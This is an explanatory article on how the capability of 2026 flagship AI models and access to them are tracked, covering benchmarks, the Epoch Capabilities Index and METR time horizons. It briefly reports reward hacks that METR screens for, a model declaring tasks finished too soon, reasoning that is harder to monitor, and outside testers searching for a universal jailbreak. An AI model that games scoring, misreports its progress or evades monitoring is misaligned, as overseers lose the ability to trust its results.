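# Tracking the capability of flagship AI models and the widening of access to them

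## What a flagship model is and what its trackers record

A flagship model is the most capable AI model that a developer offers at a given time, whether to everyone or only to selected users. These are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer. In December 2026, the flagship of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is GPT-6.2 Astra. Its rival Anthropic offers its flagship under two names, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Writers on AI also use the term "frontier" for the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, but the term is ambiguous unless they say whether unreleased models count.

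People who track flagship models record both capability, which is what a model can do when tested, and access, which is who may use it, for what, and how much. One can change without the other. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, later suspended it, and then restored it, according to the company's notices. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. A chart of public access would show a rise, a fall to zero and a second rise, while a chart of capability would show only one point, in June.

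Access to a model can be partial. A generally available model is released to any customer in supported countries under ordinary terms, while under trusted access the developer releases a model, or some of its functions, only to users it has checked. Permitted uses can also differ. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model would review code for security flaws and patch them, but it refused to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* set out a plan to relax this restriction later for defenders. Prices and usage allowances affect how much people can use a model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions until 22 June and to charge subscribers separately for it from the next day, which would have reduced how much many people used the model even though the model itself had not changed.

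Open-weight models and internal deployment fall outside this scheme of customers and terms. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and run the model outside the developer's control, so the developer cannot later suspend it. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without a public release. Outsiders usually learn of it only if the developer tells them.

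### What one model name covers

A name such as "GPT-5.6" covers several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, and trackers score each separately. GPT-6 Astra has a "Pro" variant for the more expensive plans. Even a full name can be inexact. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one programmers reach through the API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. The date of a test can matter too. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026).

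Most flagships also have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, has five levels. The setting can change a score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores at several effort levels, including 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum with the foundation's standard software. Maximum effort was also cheaper, at about $26,000 for the whole test, compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model needed fewer moves. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are the best score at any effort level, and a subscriber may well be using a different level.

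Safeguards limit misuse of a deployed model through refusals, monitoring, identity checks, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such substitution, so most users would never notice. But someone who tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks through the ordinary service would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8.

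### How often flagships appeared in 2026

The table lists the most capable model that OpenAI and Anthropic had each opened to the general public, by release date. The dates up to July come from a list maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The later dates come from the two developers' announcements, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Rojas' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

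| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | |
| 16 April | | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | |
| 28 May | | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | | Claude Fable 5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| 1 September | | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | |

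That is six releases each, or one about every eight weeks. The count depends on whether the definition of a flagship includes restricted models. In April Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders. If it counts, it was Anthropic's flagship in May and Opus 4.8 drops off the list.

Google DeepMind's flagship models are harder to count. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-August, has Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and every later Gemini model on it belongs to the lighter "Flash" line. By August the newest of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's composite index. Something similar happened at Anthropic in July, when Opus 5 turned out cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described Opus as the company's "once-flagship" line. A company's most capable model overall can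 still do worse than one of its cheaper models on many tasks.

### Benchmarks, and how they wear out

Testers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They rarely test a model without a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop during a task. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% in the standard one, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% in one that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold at a particular effort level.

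Developers publish many of their results in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards also include findings that no ranking would show. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and gave details in Astra's system card. Some results matter because they help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

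A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from release to saturation in fourteen months. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems in three tiers, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. As models improved, Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. It has fifty problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed weeks of research into a question with an answer that a computer can check. The model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, which earns one point or none.

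The best score at the launch of FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

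The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch audited the whole set and issued a second version in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that twelve Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven deleted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch had also raised the amount of text a model may process per problem tenfold in November 2025. Some of the rise must come from these changes, since a correct solution to a faulty problem can earn no point. But the changes cannot explain most of it, because thirty-one of the original fifty problems needed no correction, and when the tier opened, all the models tried on it had together solved only three.

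Small differences in score mean little once a benchmark saturates. The second version has 41 private problems, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that republishes Epoch's data, lists a score of 100% on 29 September for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models OpenAI intended to give flagship-level results for less money. The gap is a single problem, far too little to show that the cheaper model is better at mathematics. Scores are also hard to interpret at the bottom of the scale. In July 2025 Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0% on Tier 4, though nobody would have called them equally capable. Epoch AI notes that, near either end of a benchmark's scale, models with a wide range of capability get much the same score.

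The remedy is a harder test, such as the one in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models settled none. These scores are about as low as those on Tier 4 at its launch.

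### Who tracks, and what each can see

Developers have the most information about a model because they can test it before release, run it with its safeguards off, and count its users. OpenAI ran Astra without production safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have repeated that test, because the public version refuses such requests. Developers also choose which results to publish and at which settings, and they have a commercial interest in how the model appears.

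Epoch AI runs its own tests, collects other people's, and combines them into a single index. It mostly has the same access to models as a paying customer, though it sometimes gets early access, as it did for GPT-5.4. Its scores up to mid-August 2026 include Claude Fable 5 but no Mythos model. Epoch is not wholly independent of the companies it measures, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4. Epoch held back the other 20, which makes it possible to check whether OpenAI's models benefit unfairly from that access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though with so few problems the difference may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a rival index, also reports the cost of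 each task. In September it found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

METR, a non-profit research group, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. It also studies what happens inside companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which tests of a public model cannot determine.

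The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, do related work. They concentrate on dangerous abilities, and by agreement with developers they can test models before public release. They also test the models' safeguards. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first session. The public learns only part of what such institutes find, often through the developer's own account, as happened here.

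Academics generally work with released models. Some write the benchmarks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, for example, chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős. Academics can also examine the parameters of an open-weight model, but no outsider can examine those of Astra or Fable without the developer's permission.

Forecasters estimate future results using only what other trackers publish. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, users bet on the highest score by the end of 2026. Around May, bettors thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance. Astra passed 90% almost four months before the end of the year.

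## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark has stayed useful from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-6 Astra. The early ones are too easy for today's flagships, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on the recent ones. Many pairs of models have also never taken the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both problems by combining all the available scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

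### The formula

The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b as follows:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how fast the score rises around that point.

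Suppose an imaginary benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. The formula then gives these scores:

| Model's ECI | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −1 | 27% |
| 155 | 0 | 50% |
| 162.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |

Raising a model's capability from 155 to 162.5 adds 32 percentage points to its score. The next 7.5 points of capability add about 14, and as the benchmark saturates, the 7.5 after that add fewer than four. Two models at 170 and 174 would score 95.3% and 97.8%, a difference of about one question on a fifty-question test, which luck could easily produce. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, they would score 50% and 69%, a difference of nine or ten questions out of fifty.

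Slopes vary widely between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark separates similar models more sharply, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

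### Comparing models that never took the same test

Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on the same scale. For example, model A might have taken only an old benchmark, X, and model C only a new one, Y, while model B took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both slopes are 0.2 in this example. A scores 27% on X, which puts it five points below X's difficulty, and B scores 73%, which puts it five points above. B is therefore ten points more capable than A. On Y, B scores 27% and C scores 50%, so C is five points more capable than B. That makes C 15 points more capable than A, although the two have no test in common. The same scores show that Y is ten points harder than X.

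Epoch does not know the slopes in advance, so it estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. This requires a lot of overlap in the benchmarks that different models have taken. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. It also keeps old benchmarks that no current flagship needs to take, because they connect the models of 2023 to later ones. Errors accumulate across these connections, so a comparison between models released three years apart is less reliable than one between two models from the same summer that took mostly the same tests.

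The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change no predicted score, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling all of them and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A single ECI score means nothing by itself, and a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. Differences in ECI are meaningful because, on any one benchmark, a given gain always multiplies a model's predicted odds of success by the same factor. With a slope of 0.2, a five-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

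### The fit and its margins of error

Until the autumn of 2026, Epoch looked for the single set of values that best matched the scores, and it estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit 500 times on resampled data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced this method with a Bayesian fit, which starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then uses the data to narrow them down. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range. The fit produces several thousand complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each a plausible explanation of the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the index's steady rise over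 time is not built into the method.

Real scores scatter around the curve, and each benchmark has its own noise level. The scatter is widest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, but the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks. If the imaginary benchmark has a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch's prior, a model expected to score 50% will typically score within ten percentage points of that, which corresponds to about two points of ECI. A model expected to score 95% will typically score within about four percentage points, but that corresponds to nearly five points of ECI. A single result on a nearly saturated benchmark is therefore less than half as precise a measure of ECI as one in the middle of the range.

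The anchors have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's figures from 1 September 2026, which still used the older method, GPT-5.1 was close to an anchor and had an interval 2.3 points wide, while the original GPT-4's was more than nine points wide.

### The trend

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch fits one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they were released, and another to ten non-reasoning models that also had the highest ECI at release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. ECI rises by 14 points a year on the reasoning line and by 6 on the other. At 14 points a year, the best models would take about eleven months to cross the useful range of a steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI,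 and two and a half years to cross WeirdML's.

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later, in June 2026. That is a gain of 12.5 points, compared with the 11.7 predicted by the trend line. The match is unsurprising because both models are among the 13 used to fit the line, so later releases are a better test. For early September, the line predicts 165.3, and GPT-6 Astra entered the index at 166, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. For 9 November, it predicts 167.9, with a 90% prediction interval that ends just below 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The line does not reach 174 until April 2027.

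Some of this excess may come from re-estimation. Each new result changes the whole fit a little, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by November. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166 by late October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched it. The switch to the Bayesian method changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. If new data have raised the scores of recent models in general, part of Fable 5.2's six-point lead over a line drawn in September comes from that rise. Bogaart and colleagues still place Fable 5.2 above the trend that held before Astra, but they call it just one data point.

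### How firmly the index ranks the leaders

The intervals of the leading models overlap heavily. These are some of the highest scores in the September figures, with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Gemini 3.7 Flash for comparison:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
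| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, which is about five weeks of progress at the recent rate. Each has an interval about six points wide. Kimi K3 is five points behind Fable 5, but their intervals still just touch.

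This overlap makes the order of the models look more doubtful than it is, though. If Epoch has underestimated the difficulty of a benchmark used to test two models, both models' scores are too low, and the gap between them hardly changes. The Bayesian method accounts for such shared errors, because Epoch can count how many of its plausible sets of values put one model ahead of the other. By this count, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. For some pairs of models, then, a gap of a few points can be enough to tell which is more capable.

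The leading model also changes often. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Over a year, though, the frontier moves by more than twice the width of a typical interval, so the index is much better at showing a year's progress than at identifying the best model in a given month.

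### Objections to the scale

Equal steps on the index count as equal only because of the curve chosen to define it. Someone could replace each ECI value with a number that doubles every ten points and rewrite the formula to match. The predicted scores would stay the same, but the straight line would become an exponential, and no benchmark result could show which version was right. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores generally follow an S-shape as computing power grows and as time passes. That convention is reasonable, but a rise of 14 points a year on this scale does not mean that usefulness or danger grows in a straight line. Epoch AI similarly notes that the index may be linear while other things people care about are not.

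The method also uses the same curve for every kind of test, and the curve fits some tests badly. Guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options. Mistakes in the answer key, which FrontierMath had before Epoch's audit, can keep even a perfect model below 100% and can make a benchmark look harder than it is unless the analysis allows for them.

Perfect scores also cause a technical problem, because the probability distribution in Epoch's Bayesian model cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch therefore changes a perfect score to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to this step. With a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 99.9% for an AI model whose capability is about 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99% for one 23 points above. A perfect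 score gives no reason to prefer one gap over the other. An AI model's other results reduce the effect on its estimated capability, but the choice of replacement score matters most at the top of the index, because the newest flagships have the most near-perfect scores.

A single overall score also hides how a model's ability varies by subject. When GPT-6 Astra entered the index two points ahead of Fable 5.1, Lee gave it 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. (A mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well on those tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.) A programmer who chose between them by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

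Earlier models showed the same pattern. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the ones their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch later identified the main difference between models that general capability doesn't explain. It named this difference "Claudiness", which means being strong at long tasks with tools but weak at vision and mathematics.

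One remedy is to rate each model on several capabilities instead of one. An extension built outside Epoch in the summer of 2026 uses four, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks rather than questions) and "legacy QA" (old question-and-answer tests). It also includes human test-takers. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both patterns. The version with four capabilities predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a version with one.

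However, it relied much more on added assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the builders added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Four dimensions are hard to estimate reliably with the data available, although one is too few to describe the models.

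Another objection is that the choice of tests can skew the index. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Benchmark designers usually aim just beyond what current models can do. Tasks on which every model scores zero add very little information to the fit, so an ability that is not improving may leave almost no trace in the index. New benchmarks tend to have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Developers know which benchmarks are popular and can train towards them, or report only their good results. Epoch counters selective reporting with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but accepts that training towards a benchmark can still inflate a score. A useful check would be to re-estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks older than the model,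 since their designers could not have had it in mind.

### What the index predicts

The best evidence for the index is that it predicts results not used to build it. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, and METR's tests were not among the index's original inputs, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85. It was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher R² than the index, 0.97, but on only about ten models. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling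 of the time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applies the same idea to the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version that adds the company's internal benchmarks and has its own scale.

The formula also reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is weaker evidence, because the formula was fitted to those scores.

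These results suggest that models which do well on one hard test tend to do well on others, and that the index captures most of that tendency. However, a high ECI does not guarantee good everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though the two named in the title lead the index.

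### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index that averages each model's results on a common set of tests. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. An average is easier to explain than a statistical fit, and it needs no assumption about how scores depend on capability. But every model has to take the same tests, and when those tests saturate, the company must replace them, so old and new scores aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis also tracks cost, which the ECI leaves out. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and no model with a listed cost was more expensive.

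LMArena ranks models by users' preferences. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using much the same logistic curve as the ECI, but it compares models with each other rather than with benchmarks. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Unlike the ECI, this method needs many voters. Epoch leaves ratings of this type out of its index because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Votes can cover qualities that an answer key cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear, but they are a poor guide to whether a long proof is correct, because few visitors could check one. If most visitors ask questions that every flagship answers well, their votes will depend on tone and layout, and a large gain in mathematical ability may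 barely affect the ranking.

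## Measuring the length of the tasks a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures task length by how long a skilled person takes to do the task, which is easier to understand than the Epoch index's unit. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

### Timing people, then running the model

The tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest require only looking up a fact, while harder ones require training a classifier or fixing a complex system. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

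METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

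METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. It next checks for reward hacks, which are runs that earn a passing score without doing the work as intended. Other language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before anyone changes a score. METR also checks that the model had a large enough budget of text. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

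Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the model's probability of success. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right side equals zero. A higher α means a stronger model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that many variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

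### A worked example

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope β of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Human time | Doublings from 4 hours | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | −2.3 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 23% |

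A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the four-hour horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the model should succeed about 23% of the time. The same calculation in reverse gives the 80% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving four hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes.

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found about the same gap for real models. At 99% reliability, the imaginary model's horizon would be little more than a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

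Predictions far from the 50% point also depend on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which studied AI models on a collection of mathematical problems, compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time rises. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. But if the imaginary four-hour model followed the exponential curve, it would succeed on only 6% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 77 minutes.

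A 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks, and a model often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in the first version of the measurements. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person. So running a model again after it fails helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success.

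### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long the work takes a person. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because the work could easily be split among many people.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a professional's day of work, let alone automate a given share of jobs. METR's timings are closer to how long a task takes a new hire or an outside contractor than to how long it takes someone who knows the project. Real jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR (2026) notes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that its suite has no tasks involving a back-and-forth with a person. The tests therefore cannot show whether a model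 with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, with or without a manager's feedback.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes an automatic test.

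The gap can be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' ECI scores, so the ratios include any error in that step. The direction of the gap is better supported than its size, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

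### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues published the first estimates, now called version 1.0, in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. For seven months, that factor is about 3.3, so if the leading model had a one-hour horizon, the leading model a year later would have a horizon of about three hours and 20 minutes.

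In January 2026 METR replaced this suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days under version 1.0 to 131 days under version 1.1.

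Part of the reason is that the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

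The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the original GPT-4 under version 1.0 and 91 times under version 1.1. Neither model had changed, but the new figure implies about 6.5 doublings over the same period instead of 5.7. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for little of the difference. Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, but this is weak confirmation because the versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

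The choice of starting date matters even more than the version:

| Version | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2025) | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 1.0, recalculated in January 2026 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

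"METR's doubling time" could mean growth of anywhere from three to seventeen times a year, depending on the version and starting date.

### Running out of hard tasks

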